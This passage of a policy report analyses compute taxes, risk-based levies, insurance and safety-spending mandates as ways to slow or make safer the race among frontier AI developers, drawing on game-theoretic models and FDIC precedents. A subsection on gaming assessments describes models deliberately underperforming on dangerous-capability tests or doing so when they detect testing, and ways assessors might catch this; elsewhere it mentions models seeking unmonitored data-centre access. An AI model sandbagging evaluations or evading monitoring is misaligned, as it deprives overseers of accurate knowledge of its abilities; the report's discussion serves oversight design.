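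Which developer to subsidise also depends on θ. Jensen and colleagues model two developers, one twice as productive as the other, and let the government halve the price of compute for either. When each developer can cause a disaster and θ is low, subsidising the stronger one is worse for safety than subsidising the weaker one, because a wider gap pushes the weaker one to cut corners on safety. When θ is moderately high, subsidising the stronger one is best, because its larger lead puts it under less pressure. When θ is very high, the government should not subsidise either.

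Subsidising the less cautious developer can be safer than subsidising the more cautious one. Jensen and colleagues found this in several of the cases they tested in which one developer's estimate of the harm it would suffer from a disaster was twice its rival's. With the subsidy, the less cautious developer no longer had to neglect safety to keep up, and the cautious developer did not reduce its own safety much in response. When developers disagree about how hard safety is to achieve, subsidising the one that thinks it is harder is reliably better only if the disagreement is large and only the winner can cause a disaster.

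These results leave out several ways developers could respond to a real tax. In the model, developers can't enter or leave the race. Compute is their only input, so they can't hire more researchers or buy better data when chips become expensive. They each choose once, all at the same time, so the model cannot show how much a tax delays anything or what people outside the companies might learn during the delay. Jensen and colleagues checked their claims at many sets of parameter values but did not prove them mathematically.

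### The price of one more month

In a newer model, from Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), developers mainly choose how fast to advance. Three identical developers start with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and race towards AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each chooses what share of its compute to spend on capability research. Another 5 percent goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers.

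At a research share of 50 percent, the race takes 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. A catastrophe caused by any developer wipes out the value of all three. If they survive, a developer that arrives early is more likely to win a large commercial prize. A developer one year ahead of two tied rivals wins it 55 percent of the time, compared with one-third when all three are tied.

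Gan calculates a hurdle for each developer, which is the smallest reduction in cumulative hazard for which it would accept another month of delay. For three racing developers, the hurdle is 8.3 percent a month. That reduction would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 73 percent. Under a common rule that slows all developers equally to maximise their joint value, the hurdle is only 0.25 percent.

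To see where the difference comes from, consider a developer that delays for a month alone. It loses 0.25 percent of its value because its earnings arrive later, and another 2.5 percent because its rivals become likelier to win the prize. Its own research produces only a third of the shared hazard, so its delay brings only a third of the reduction that would come from all three delaying. To make up for a loss of 2.75 percent, the full reduction has to be three times as large, or about 8.3 percent. In general, the hurdle is:

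N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

Here N is the number of developers and r is the monthly discount rate (0.25 percent). The parameter κ measures how much each month's lead helps in the contest (0.075), and π is the prize's share of the developers' combined value (one-half). Under a common rule, the developers arrive together and one of them still gets the prize, so waiting reduces their combined value only through discounting.

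Gan also removes the contest and the shared hazard one at a time. The results are below, with the length of the race in the second row calculated from Gan's equations:

| Situation | Hurdle (% a month) | Research share (%) | Length of race (months) | Chance of catastrophe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing developers | 8.3 | 50 | 18 | 75 |
| Each counts the full shared hazard of its own research | 2.75 | 3.1 | 37 | 33 |
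| Speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.75 | 0.33 | 55 | 12 |
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06 | 69 | 6 |

### Charging for the shared hazard

The second row of the table comes closest to a Pigouvian tax. Each developer still competes for the prize, but it now counts the damage its research does to its rivals as well as itself. It cuts its research share from 50 to 3.1 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 33 percent. Gan does not present this as a tax, so treating it as one is an interpretation.

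By a rough calculation, a developer that speeds up by a month at a research share of 3.1 percent adds about 0.9 percentage points to the shared hazard, which costs each of the three developers about 0.9 percent of its value. The developer already bears its own loss, so the charge has to cover the losses of its two rivals. That comes to about 1.8 percent of one company's value for each month saved, or about $18 billion for a company worth $1 trillion. A charge of about $27 billion a month would slow developers to the pace of the common rule.

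Even the larger charge covers only the losses of the three companies, so a full Pigouvian tax would be much higher.

A tax office can't observe months saved, so it would have to tax compute. If the price elasticity of demand is 1, cutting the research share 16-fold, from 50 to 3.1 percent, would take a tax of about 1,500 percent on research compute, far above any rate lawmakers have proposed. Gan's model does not include the price of compute, so it can't be used to confirm this figure.

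The inputs are judgments, not measurements. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 percent chance of catastrophe from the AI Futures Project, as in his earlier model. He assumes that developers spend half their compute on capability research, then sets the strength of the contest so that they choose that share. The 8.3 percent hurdle follows from these choices, so citing it as evidence that real developers race because of the prize would be circular.

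If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75 percent, the racing hurdle falls to 1.7 percent a month. Each developer again chooses a research share of 3.1 percent when it counts the full hazard of its own research, and Gan's results imply that the chance of catastrophe then falls from 25 to about 8 percent. A charge for the hazard would remove about four-fifths of the extra risk from racing, compared with about three-fifths in the 75 percent case. Below a full-speed risk of about 12 percent, developers would want to spend more than half their compute on research even without a contest, so the model can no longer explain why they would choose to spend half. Surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites have median estimates of 5 to 10 percent, though these are not for a race at full speed.

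A flat tax on profits would not slow this race, because it would take the same fraction of a developer's value whether it won or lost, and whether it hurried or waited, so its best choice would stay the same. A tax on the prize alone would work better. In Gan's model, the prize is three times the value each developer keeps without winning. Taking away two-thirds of the prize would cut the research share to about 8 percent and the chance of catastrophe to 49 percent. In practice, a government would struggle to separate the reward for arriving first from the ordinary profits of a good company.

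Using tax revenue to make safety research more productive would help less than expected, because safer research gives developers a reason to hurry. In Gan's model, making safety research 25 percent more productive would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 63 percent if developers kept their research share at 50 percent. Instead, they raise it to 61 percent, so the chance falls only to 66 percent.

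A charge on only one developer would also achieve little. If one developer slows to the common rule's pace, the other two cut their research share from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. This reduction is about a quarter of what a common rule achieves. Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and three other companies signed the White House accord of September 2026, which covers safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. Gan therefore concludes that it won't slow the race.

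Developers would also slow to the common pace if they published all their capability findings immediately, because nobody could then get ahead. In practice, developers publish late and leave things out, and foreign rivals could also use what they publish.

### Fewer developers

A high tax could push weaker developers out of the race. Gan finds that fewer racing developers means a slower race:

| Number of developers | Hurdle (% a month) | Research share (%) | Length of race (months) | Chance of catastrophe (%) |
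|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 5.0 | 11 | 27.7 | 53 |
| Three | 8.3 | 50 | 18 | 75 |
| Four | 10.6 | 95 | 14.6 | 81 |

With four developers, all compute outside the fixed safety share goes to research. With two, each developer has only one rival to take the prize from, and its own research accounts for half of the shared hazard instead of a third.

In the table, the total hazard at a given research share is assumed not to depend on the number of developers. If each developer instead adds a fixed amount of hazard, each one's research share may fall as others join. Even so, the total risk rises in Gan's examples with one to five developers.

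Gan's model does not show that a tax could lower the risk from 75 to 53 percent by driving out one company. The model's three developers are identical, whereas a tax would first drive out companies that were not in the lead. Gan also assumes that each developer's compute stays the same when the number of developers changes, but the survivors might buy a failed company's chips and hire its researchers.

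*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. If the industry's total resources are fixed, splitting them among more firms shifts resources towards speed and raises the chance of doom once someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI). This supports Gan's finding that fewer racing developers are safer, and in this model the result holds even when the remaining firms inherit the resources of those that leave.

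In this model, a tax that leaves each firm with fewer resources always delays AGI, but it can make AGI more or less dangerous when it arrives. The effect on danger depends on whether the number of firms is above or below a critical level. Firms expect to gain from building AGI when their number is below that level, and expect to lose but race anyway when it is above.

In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works, Dziuda explains that a firm that leaves the race would still suffer from a catastrophe caused by another, so it may as well stay and try to win. According to the article, extra resources may improve safety when there are only a few firms. If so, a tax would make AGI more dangerous in a small market and less dangerous in a crowded one. Dziuda says "the answer isn't always to tax or restrict resources", and a government might limit the number of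 competitors and then support those that remain.

A compute tax could therefore reduce the risk at first by pushing firms out of a crowded market, then increase it by taking resources that the remaining firms would have spent on safety. Exempting safety research from the tax would reduce the second danger. Nobody knows what the critical number of firms is in the real industry, or whether OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and their closest rivals already exceed it.

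Competition may also keep too many firms out. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies when firms deploy AI that might be unsafe. The advantage of going first can lead them to deploy too early, especially if their systems are built in similar ways. But firms may also hold back and let a rival run the risky experiment. Fewer firms then enter the market than would maximize their joint profits, and a compute tax could discourage entry further. This matters less if the main concern is catastrophe, because joint profits do not include the public's losses, and the public may prefer fewer entrants.

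### When developers can slow down together

Competing developers may sometimes slow down without a tax. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed at any time and respond to each other. Safety knowledge advances at a constant speed g, measured as a fraction of a firm's maximum development speed. There is no danger while the leading model stays within what safety knowledge can handle. Beyond that point, both firms face a hazard that would permanently end their profits.

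A firm's profit grows at rate a when it develops at full speed, and shrinks at rate b when its rival does. In the simplest version, the hazard is a constant h whenever the leading model is ahead of safety. Starting from a tie at the edge of safety, there are three possible outcomes:

- If h is below (1 − g)(a − b), the firms race.
- If h is between (1 − g)(a − b) and (1 − g)a, they may either race or advance together at the speed of safety, and neither gains by departing from whichever they are doing.
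- If h is above (1 − g)a, advancing together is still stable, but permanent racing is not.

Suppose a is 20 percent a year, b is 15 percent and g is one-half. The firms race if the hazard is below 2.5 percent a year, and permanent racing cannot be sustained if it is above 10 percent. If safety advances at 80 percent of full speed rather than half, these limits fall to 1 and 4 percent. Faster safety progress makes cooperation easier because firms give up less growth by waiting for it.

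Firms in this model pay nothing for development, so it does not include a compute tax. But suppose a charge that rises with a firm's capability lowers a from 20 to 17 percent, with g at one-half. The lower limit would fall to 1 percent, so at a hazard of 2 percent a year, firms that could previously only race could advance together. The upper limit would fall to 8.5 percent, so permanent racing would no longer be stable at a hazard of 9 percent. Fudenberg and Koh also note that firms would cooperate more easily if they counted society's losses, as they would under a Pigouvian tax.

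In the middle range, a temporary tax might be enough. If it led both firms to slow down, neither would have a reason to speed up again after it ended, as long as each expected the other to stay slow. This is an inference from the model, and it would fail if safety had already fallen far behind. In that case the leading firm would keep racing, because safety would take too long to catch up and the danger would remain in the meantime.

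Cooperation is harder if developers can hide their strongest models, because a firm can build a lead before its rival notices and responds. In the middle range, Fudenberg and Koh find that joint restraint survives only if models stay secret for a short enough time before release. A compute tax could help, since it would require developers to report how much compute they use. If the tax office published those totals every month, a developer would notice a sudden increase in a rival's compute use well before the rival released a new model, though it still wouldn't know what the model could do.

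## Levies that rise with assessed risk

To set a risk levy, a government needs people who can examine each developer's internal operations and estimate how likely the developer is to cause a catastrophe.

"The AI Trilemma", a *Foreign Affairs* essay co-written by Sebastian Mallaby, proposes a "risk tax" on AI. The trilemma is that American policymakers want to stay ahead of China, calm an anxious public and keep innovation alive, but these goals partly conflict. Mallaby discusses the essay in *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the “Singularity Delusion”*, a Council on Foreign Relations interview recorded in June 2026. In the interview, he calls for a federal authority that would test every frontier model before release and could block dangerous ones, much as the Food and Drug Administration does with medicines. The authority he describes could only approve or reject a model, but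 its tests could also help set a levy.

### From evidence to a bill

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* sketches how outsiders could assess a developer. The government would appoint several independent assessors and give them the same access as an employee. They could check how the company divides its compute, test its unreleased models, read its safety incident reports, and find out whether it has trained its models to appear safer than they are. Because developers would worry about their trade secrets, the AI Futures Project suggests using AI systems for some of the auditing, since their memory can be wiped afterwards.

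Each assessor would estimate the risk over a specific future period, because a record of past accidents is little use when the first accident could be irreversible. The estimate would therefore depend partly on the company's plans, such as what it would do if its next training run produced a more capable model than expected, or if it caught a model trying to get unmonitored access to its data centre.

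Turning such evidence into a probability is the hardest step. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes dividing the work among three groups. Scenario writers, working independently of insurance underwriters, describe possible catastrophes in detail. The underwriters estimate how likely and how costly each one is, and decision-makers combine the results. US insurers already do something similar for terrorism. In 2024, a federal programme asked them to estimate their losses from an imagined car bomb in Atlanta, and specified the street corner, the amount of radioactive caesium and the direction of the wind.

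To set a risk levy, assessors could add up the probabilities of different scenarios for one developer. If an assessor estimates that over the next three months there is a 4 in 100,000 chance that criminals steal a model and use it to start a pandemic, and a 2 in 100,000 chance that the company loses control of a model, the total is about 6 in 100,000.

The AI Futures Project would then take a weighted average of the assessors' estimates, using the same weights for every company. A pessimistic assessor would raise the average for all developers, and the government could not give that assessor extra weight when judging a company it disliked. The AI Futures Project would use the average to enforce a limit on each company's risk, but it also lists taxes as a possible tool. A Pigouvian levy would equal the average probability of a catastrophe multiplied by the loss it would cause.

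A quarterly assessment would suit ordinary changes in a developer's security or staffing. But a developer's risk can change in a day if it finishes training a stronger model or discovers that someone has stolen one. The law could require a new assessment after events like these and apply the new rate from the day of the event. Otherwise a developer could start its most dangerous work just after an assessment and keep paying the lower rate until the next one.

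A developer that disagrees with its bill would need access to the assessors' evidence and a way to appeal, perhaps to a panel that neither it nor the assessors chose. It should pay first and get a refund with interest if it wins, so that it gains nothing by drawing out the case. Factual errors, such as an assessor believing that hundreds of employees could copy a model when only ten could, would be the easiest to correct. The panel would find it harder to decide whether a risk estimate of 6 in 100,000 should have been 3 in 100,000.

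### Two developers with equal compute

Suppose developers A and B each spend $2 billion on compute in a quarter, and a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. Three assessors have weights of 40, 30 and 30 percent. They put A's chance of causing a catastrophe during the quarter at 2, 1 and 5 in 100,000, for a weighted average of 2.6. B has weak security and hardly monitors the models it uses internally, so their estimates for B are higher, at 6, 4 and 14, for a weighted average of 7.8. A owes $260 million, or 13 percent of its compute spending, while B owes $780 million, or 39 percent.

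Each developer can add two safeguards. Better protection against theft costs $100 million a quarter and closer monitoring of internal models costs $40 million. The invented figures below show how much each safeguard would reduce the levy:

| Millions of dollars a quarter | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Levy at the start | 260 | 780 |
| Saving from theft protection (cost: 100) | 50 | 300 |
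| Saving from monitoring (cost: 40) | 60 | 100 |
| Levy after adding the worthwhile safeguards | 200 | 380 |

Company A adds only the monitoring and is $20 million better off, while company B adds both safeguards and is $260 million better off. A is right to refuse the theft protection because its security is already good, and it would spend $100 million to prevent $50 million of expected harm. A flat compute tax of 26 percent would initially raise the same total from the two companies, but neither could reduce its tax by adding a safeguard.

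A risk levy could also reward methods that a compute tax would discourage. The AI Futures Project gives the example of an algorithm that is safer but ten times less efficient. A developer that switched to it would pay ten times as much under a compute tax for the same result, but could pay less under a risk levy.

The more the levy leads companies to add safeguards, the less it slows training. If the government charged A and B their original 13 and 39 percent as taxes on compute, the earlier formula (with an elasticity of 1 and fivefold annual growth) gives a delay of just under a month for A and about two and a half months for B. After they add the safeguards and their rates fall, the delays shrink to about three weeks and a little under six weeks. This outcome suits a government that only wants to reduce the danger from the companies it assesses, but it gives schools, courts and foreign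 governments less time to prepare.

A quarterly levy would also do little to encourage safety research that takes years to produce results, because the developer would pay for the research now without any immediate change in its score. The AI Futures Project recognises this weakness in its proposal and adds that short-term assessments may not account for how one company's progress helps others, for instance when a rival copies its models.

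### Risk-based charges on banks

For more than 30 years, US banks have paid charges based on risk. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) repays depositors when a bank fails, using premiums it collects from banks. *A History of Risk-Based Premiums at the FDIC* (Garnett, Henry and colleagues, 2020) reports that all banks paid the same rate for almost 60 years. A bank that took more risk could therefore leave part of the cost to other banks. After many bank failures in the 1980s and early 1990s, Congress ordered the FDIC to take risk into account when setting premiums.

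The system it introduced in 1993 used two measures. One was a bank's capital, which is the money from shareholders that absorbs losses before depositors are affected. The other was a confidential rating by government supervisors. The annual premiums for 1993 to 1995, in cents per $100 of deposits, were:

| Capital | Healthy | Supervisory concern | Substantial concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 23 | 26 | 29 |
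| Adequately capitalized | 26 | 29 | 30 |
| Less than adequately capitalized | 29 | 30 | 31 |

The riskiest banks paid premiums only about a third higher than the safest banks did. For a bank with $1 billion of deposits, the difference was $800,000 a year. The bank could earn an extra $1.4 million a year by making $700 million of riskier loans at an interest rate 0.2 percentage points higher, so the higher premium alone would hardly have discouraged the bank from making them.

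Garnett and colleagues explain that the FDIC kept the range narrow because most banks were in the safest group and it needed their money to rebuild its fund. It also feared that a high premium would push a weak bank closer to failure. An AI regulator might likewise hesitate to charge a struggling developer a high levy, although driving out a dangerous company could be a good result.

A few years later, the premiums almost disappeared because the law did not let the FDIC charge banks with plenty of capital and good ratings once the fund had reached a certain level. More than 95 percent of banks paid nothing for almost ten years, until Congress changed the law in 2006. During that time, a bank in the safest group could take somewhat more risk without paying for it. An AI levy would have the same flaw if it stopped once it had raised enough money.

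The present system for large banks looks more like a levy on expected harm. The FDIC's *Assessment Rate Adjustment Guidelines for Large and Highly Complex Institutions* (2011) describes a performance score and a loss severity score, which the FDIC combines into a total score and can then adjust. These play roughly the same roles as the probability of a catastrophe and its cost. The FDIC limits the total score to between 30 and 90 and converts it to a rate with this formula:

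rate = minimum + (1.4245 × (score ÷ 100)³ − 0.0385) × (maximum − minimum)

The minimum annual rate was 5 cents per $100 and the maximum was 32 cents, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2023). The FDIC applies the rate to a base of roughly the bank's assets minus its shareholders' capital. *Assessments, Large Bank Pricing* explains that the bank pays a quarter of the annual amount each quarter. For a bank with a base of $100 billion, lowering its score from 90 to 80 saves about $83 million a year, while lowering it from 50 to 40 saves about $23 million, so the riskiest banks have the most to gain from improving.

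After further adjustments, rates for large banks in the 2023 rules run from 2.5 to 42 cents, so the riskiest can pay almost 17 times the rate of the safest. That is a much stronger incentive than in 1993. But banking rules and supervision also became stricter over the same period, so it is hard to tell how much safer the premiums have made banks.

The world's largest banks also face a capital surcharge, which makes them fund more of their business with shareholders' money. Shareholders usually demand a higher return than lenders, so the surcharge puts a price on risk even though the government doesn't collect it. The international formula averages a bank's share of the world total in five categories: size, complexity, cross-border business, links to other financial firms, and services that would be hard to replace. US regulators also use a second method that counts short-term borrowing.

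The surcharge rises in steps. Under the international formula, a bank with an average share just below 4.3 percent has a surcharge of 2 percent of its risk-weighted assets (its assets adjusted for risk). At 4.3 percent, the surcharge rises to 2.5 percent. A bank with $1.5 trillion of risk-weighted assets would then need another $7.5 billion of capital.

Much of the data comes from the end of the year, so a bank close to a step can shrink some of its business in December and rebuild it in January. Central-bank researchers have found such dips. In 2024 the Basel Committee, which writes the international rules, proposed using averages over the year instead. An AI developer could similarly suspend its riskiest internal work while the assessors visit. A levy would be harder to game if it used records from the whole quarter and rose smoothly with risk.

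### Liability and compulsory insurance

Like a Pigouvian tax, liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes. But a court assesses that harm after it happens, so no official has to estimate the risk in advance.

Liability is a much weaker deterrent when the harm exceeds everything the company owns, a situation lawyers call being judgment-proof. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer's own expected loss is only $100 million because it can lose at most $1 trillion. A safeguard that costs $300 million and halves the risk would prevent $500 million of expected harm but save the developer only $50 million, so a developer that cared only about money would not buy it. If the developer instead paid a levy equal to the expected harm, the safeguard would cut that levy from $1 billion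 to $500 million and be worth buying.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines whether compulsory insurance could make AI developers more careful. Insurance might make them less careful, because the insurer pays for the damage. But an insurer can also charge risky customers more, inspect them, and refuse to cover those that lack basic safeguards. Trout works for a company that insures AI, although the company did not fund the research.

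He considers a claim of $20 billion, which he thinks is roughly the most insurers could cover. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could clearly pay that themselves, but he finds it plausible that many AI start-ups could not. His figures are from mid-2025, when investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion and Anthropic at about $60 billion. By May 2026, $20 billion was only about 2 percent of Anthropic's value.

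Trout was surprised to conclude that companies' inability to pay for accidents is not the main problem. He doubts that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. He thinks insurance could do more to correct the effects of the race for market share, the founders' overconfidence, and the lack of investment in safety research that also benefits competitors.

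The value of mandatory insurance depends on the details of the mandate. Trout expects little from a broad mandate, such as one requiring $100 million of cover for many kinds of harm, because insurers would exclude catastrophes if they could and the largest developers would insure themselves through subsidiaries. He prefers a narrow mandate that requires a few frontier developers to carry at least $2 billion of cover for specific catastrophes and bars them from insuring through their own subsidiaries.

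The market would probably not offer such policies by itself. After talking with insurers, Trout expects a few to offer cover of a few hundred million dollars, at an annual premium of 6 to 10 percent of the insured amount, but hardly any to go much above $500 million. He suggests that developers set up a jointly owned insurer, as nuclear plant operators did, and that the government threaten to make insurance companies provide the cover if the developers don't. A single insurer would have more reason to pay for safety research because it would have no competitors who could use the results.

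The premiums would be too small to slow training much. At a 10 percent premium, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year, or about 1 percent of Anthropic's annual compute spending at its early 2026 rate. Even if the premium rose in proportion to compute, it would delay training by two or three days, assuming an elasticity of 1. Most of any benefit would come from the insurer's inspections and conditions.

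The insurer's own losses are also limited. A policy with a $2 billion limit costs it the same whether the disaster does $2 billion or $10 trillion of damage. It would therefore try to prevent any disaster above the limit, but it would have no financial reason to try harder to prevent the worst ones. A risk levy can cover the full harm, and unlike a lawsuit, it does not depend on victims proving who caused their losses. But the assessor, unlike an insurer, may lose nothing by underestimating a risk.

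### Weak risk estimates

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) called estimates of AI risk "highly unreliable" and advised companies not to base important decisions on them alone. Outside assessment has improved since then, but the AI Futures Project notes that the voluntary risk report by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, contains no numerical estimate.

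Bank deposit insurance premiums are a limited model for an AI levy. The FDIC revised its pricing for large banks in 2011 and for small banks in 2016, after hundreds of bank failures. AI assessors have no catastrophes to learn from, and Carpenter and colleagues point out that nobody has yet imagined many of the possible AI disasters. A levy based on the total risk from known scenarios would leave those out.

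Insurers have had mixed success with unfamiliar risks. Trout reports that US cyber insurers paid out only 32.4 percent of their premiums in 2017, despite two major attacks that year. Life insurers, which plan for epidemics, coped fairly well with Covid-19. Cyber insurers did not anticipate that criminals would exploit the switch to working from home, and business interruption insurers did not foresee long lockdowns. Trout concludes that insurers can price the risks they anticipate but fail badly with those they don't.

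Some estimates of risk would make a levy impossible to pay. In one example from the AI Futures Project, regulation reduces the chance of an AI takeover from 75 percent in a full-speed race to about 40 percent. With three companies, this works out at a risk of about 1 percent per company per month, more than 1,000 times A's risk in the earlier example. If a takeover cost $10 trillion, each company would owe $100 billion a month.

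A single assessor could have a similar effect. If B's third assessor had estimated 1 in 100 instead of 14 in 100,000, the higher weighted average would have raised B's levy for the quarter to over $30 billion. If the levy were based on the median estimate, B would owe $600 million, but the government would be ignoring an assessor who might have noticed something the others missed.

Errors that affect all developers equally do less harm. If every estimate were twice as high as it should be, A and B would both pay too much, and the levy would give them the wrong incentive for how much to spend on safety. But B, the more dangerous company, would still pay three times as much as A and save more by improving its security.

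Trout argues that an insurer that can't judge a company's safeguards can still usefully charge it according to the size of its operations, since this at least discourages excessive activity. For AI training, however, a levy based only on size would differ little from a compute tax.

A government could base the levy on things that are easier to check than risk itself. Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk estimates to help decide which model capabilities need extra safeguards, then relying mainly on capability tests for individual decisions. A levy could similarly use a table of rates like the FDIC's from 1993. The rows might show what a developer's strongest model can do, and the columns might show how well the developer protects and monitors it. Developers would know in advance how much a safeguard would save them, but they would have little reason to exceed the requirements for a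 column, and the table could soon be out of date.

### Gaming the tests and pressuring the assessors

A levy gives developers a financial reason to look safe. If B could halve its assessed risk by making its models seem weaker than they are, it would save $390 million in one quarter. It might train a model to do badly on dangerous tasks, or make little effort to bring out its full ability. A model might also underperform without the developer intending it, if it could detect that it was being tested.

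The AI Futures Project thinks assessors could probably detect deliberate underperformance. They could give the model extra training on the tested tasks to see whether hidden skills appear, and use AI auditors to search the developer's work for signs that it trained the model to fail. How the developer uses the model would also be evidence. If a developer has a model write most of its research code but the model fails simple programming tests, the assessors should not accept the low score. They could charge for the highest capability they can't rule out, which would give the developer a reason to help them test the model properly.

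Developers could also pressure the assessors. In the earlier example, persuading the third assessor to lower B's estimate from 14 to 8 in 100,000 would save B $180 million, which is probably far more than the assessor's fee. Assessors would be less exposed to this pressure if the government chose and paid them, rotated them between companies and barred them from taking jobs at a developer for some years afterwards. The job ban would make assessors harder to recruit, because most people with the right skills work at AI companies or might want to.

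Several assessors are harder to influence than one, but they may share blind spots if they all trained at the same few companies. Koessler and colleagues also warn that a limit on risk may lead companies to produce artificially low estimates. A levy gives companies an even stronger incentive to do this, because any reduction in the estimate saves them money, even if it wouldn't bring them below a limit.

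### Political misuse

A government could also abuse a risk levy. The AI Futures Project considers risk assessments more vulnerable to abuse than compute limits, which apply equally to every frontier company. The government could choose assessors who dislike a certain company, and the company would struggle to prove that they were biased.

The US government has already treated AI developers differently from one another without a levy. In the Council on Foreign Relations interview, Mallaby says the Trump administration restricted Anthropic's Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, later allowed a wider release, and then told the company to withdraw it. He calls this arbitrary because OpenAI also had a powerful hacking model and was not told to withdraw it. The two models may have differed in ways outsiders could not see, but the case shows how hard it is to tell a judgment about danger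 from a political one.

Fixed weights, published rules and appeals to a court would make abuse harder. Publishing the full assessments would help too, but thieves could use them to find the company with the weakest security. The FDIC faced a similar conflict and restricted the disclosure of banks' risk classifications.

Congress could also limit how far an assessment can change a developer's bill, for example by setting a flat compute tax and letting the assessment raise or lower it by up to half. With a flat tax of 26 percent, A and B could still pay their original 13 and 39 percent, but an official who wanted to ruin B could not charge it more. But a developer far more dangerous than B would also pay no more than 39 percent, so the government would need a separate power to stop it.

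## Requirements to spend on safety

A safety-spending mandate takes no money from a developer, but it still makes capability research more expensive. If the law requires a developer to put 25 percent of its research budget into safety, every $3 of capability research obliges it to spend $1 on safety. Capability research then costs a third more, as it would under a 33 percent tax. For a required share m, the implicit tax rate is:

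m ÷ (1 − m)

Requiring developers to spend 5 percent of their budget on safety works like a tax of about 5 percent on the rest of their spending. Requiring one-third works like a 50 percent tax, and requiring half works like a 100 percent tax.

The extra burden is smaller for a developer that already does some safety work. A developer that puts 6 percent of its research budget into safety already spends about 6 cents on safety for each dollar of capability research. A 25 percent mandate would raise that to 33 cents, increasing the combined cost by about a quarter. By the earlier formula, with fivefold annual growth in training compute, this would delay a training run by about seven weeks if the elasticity is 1 and about two weeks if it is 0.3. Senator Gallego's 10 percent excise would cause less than half that delay.

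The developer may also recover part of what it spends on safety. If each required dollar prevents 40 cents' worth of product failures, a 25 percent mandate adds a net 20 cents to the cost of a dollar of capability research, rather than 33 cents.

### Money, compute or a public fund

Suppose a developer spends $4 billion a year on research. A rule that 25 percent of this money must go to safety would require it to spend $1 billion, which it could divide between people and chips as it chose. But the developer also sets its own internal prices. If it charges its safety team $4 an hour for a chip that costs it $2, the $1 billion buys 250 million chip-hours instead of 500 million. A rich developer could also raise about $1 billion more from investors and leave its capability research unchanged.

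Money helps less when the requirement is a share of compute, because large data centres take about two years to build. To reach a 25 percent share, a developer with 100,000 research chips, of which 6,000 do safety work, would have to move 19,000 chips out of capability research. This would cut capability research compute by 20 percent, regardless of the developer's price elasticity. The developer could avoid the cut by moving about 25,000 chips from serving customers to safety work, unless the law also protected the customers' share.

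The law should measure the safety share in calculations instead of chips, or the developer would give its oldest hardware to the safety team. Requiring a share of compute also doesn't ensure that the developer hires enough safety researchers. A company with too few could fill the quota by repeating old experiments.

A mandate could also let a developer pay any shortfall into a public fund. A developer that owes $1 billion of safety work and does $600 million itself would pay the remaining $400 million. The fund could support researchers independent of the company, but they would need access to its models to study the newest dangers. An honest developer would usually prefer to do the work itself because it would learn about its own models. A dishonest developer would usually prefer this too, because it could label capability research as safety work and benefit more from that than from paying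 into the fund. Auditors would therefore still need to check what developers count as safety work.

Payments into a federal fund would count as revenue, which might help this design comply with the Byrd rule in the Senate. This argument would be weak if Congress expected developers to pay almost nothing into the fund.

### Proposed shares

In 2024, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called for spending at least a third of AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use, as Gan (2026) recounts in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. "Ethical use" could include a lot of work that does nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

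In 2023, OpenAI made a narrower promise to devote 20 percent of the compute it had secured up to then, spread over four years, to research on keeping superintelligent AI under control. A promise based on existing compute becomes a smaller share of the total as the company grows. If a company's compute triples every year, a fifth of today's stock will be only about 2 percent of its stock in two years.

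In August 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed requiring developers to use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research that they publish. Developers could also donate the safety compute to outside nonprofits. At most 5 percent would be left for capability research, so each unit of compute used for capability research would be accompanied by at least 5 units for safety research and 14 for serving customers.

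The customer floor would cause most of the slowdown. A developer that now spends half its compute on capability research would have to cut that share tenfold, to 5 percent. If its total compute grew fivefold a year, it would need about 17 months to return to its current level of research compute. The AI Futures Project assumes that the required safety research would also advance capabilities, by about as much as spending another 5 percent of compute on capability research. On that assumption, the effective cut is only fivefold and the delay is one year.

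Customers pay for the compute they use, so this floor costs a developer much less than leaving chips idle. It would still be a drastic change for Anthropic, since paying customers accounted for at most 27 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026. Anthropic says demand has historically exceeded its capacity, according to Gan, but nobody knows whether customers would buy more than twice as much compute at prices Anthropic would accept.

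A developer could try to get around the requirement by having its customers do research for it. For example, an outside company could rent the model, have it attempt thousands of programming tasks, and sell the graded attempts back as training data. The AI Futures Project therefore proposes forbidding developers to buy AI-generated data or to train on what their customers do with the models. Auditors inside each developer would check how it uses compute, and whistleblower protections would make cheating riskier.

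The AI Futures Project is confident that strict limits would make sense once AI can fully automate software engineering, which its members' median forecasts put between 2027 and 2030. Until then, it recommends a trial with a safety floor of 5 to 20 percent. It argues that fixed shares gain most of their extra time while models are still relatively weak, and it would rather have that time later, when models are more dangerous but can also do more of the safety research.

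### What developers disclose

Anthropic estimates that about 6 percent of its research compute went to safety in one week of 2026, according to Gan. The estimate relies on staff labelling the work as best they could, and a single week may not be typical.

If the 6 percent held for the whole first half of 2026, Anthropic spent less than $400 million on safety compute in those six months. A safety minimum of 25 percent of all compute would have required $2.2 billion, almost six times as much.

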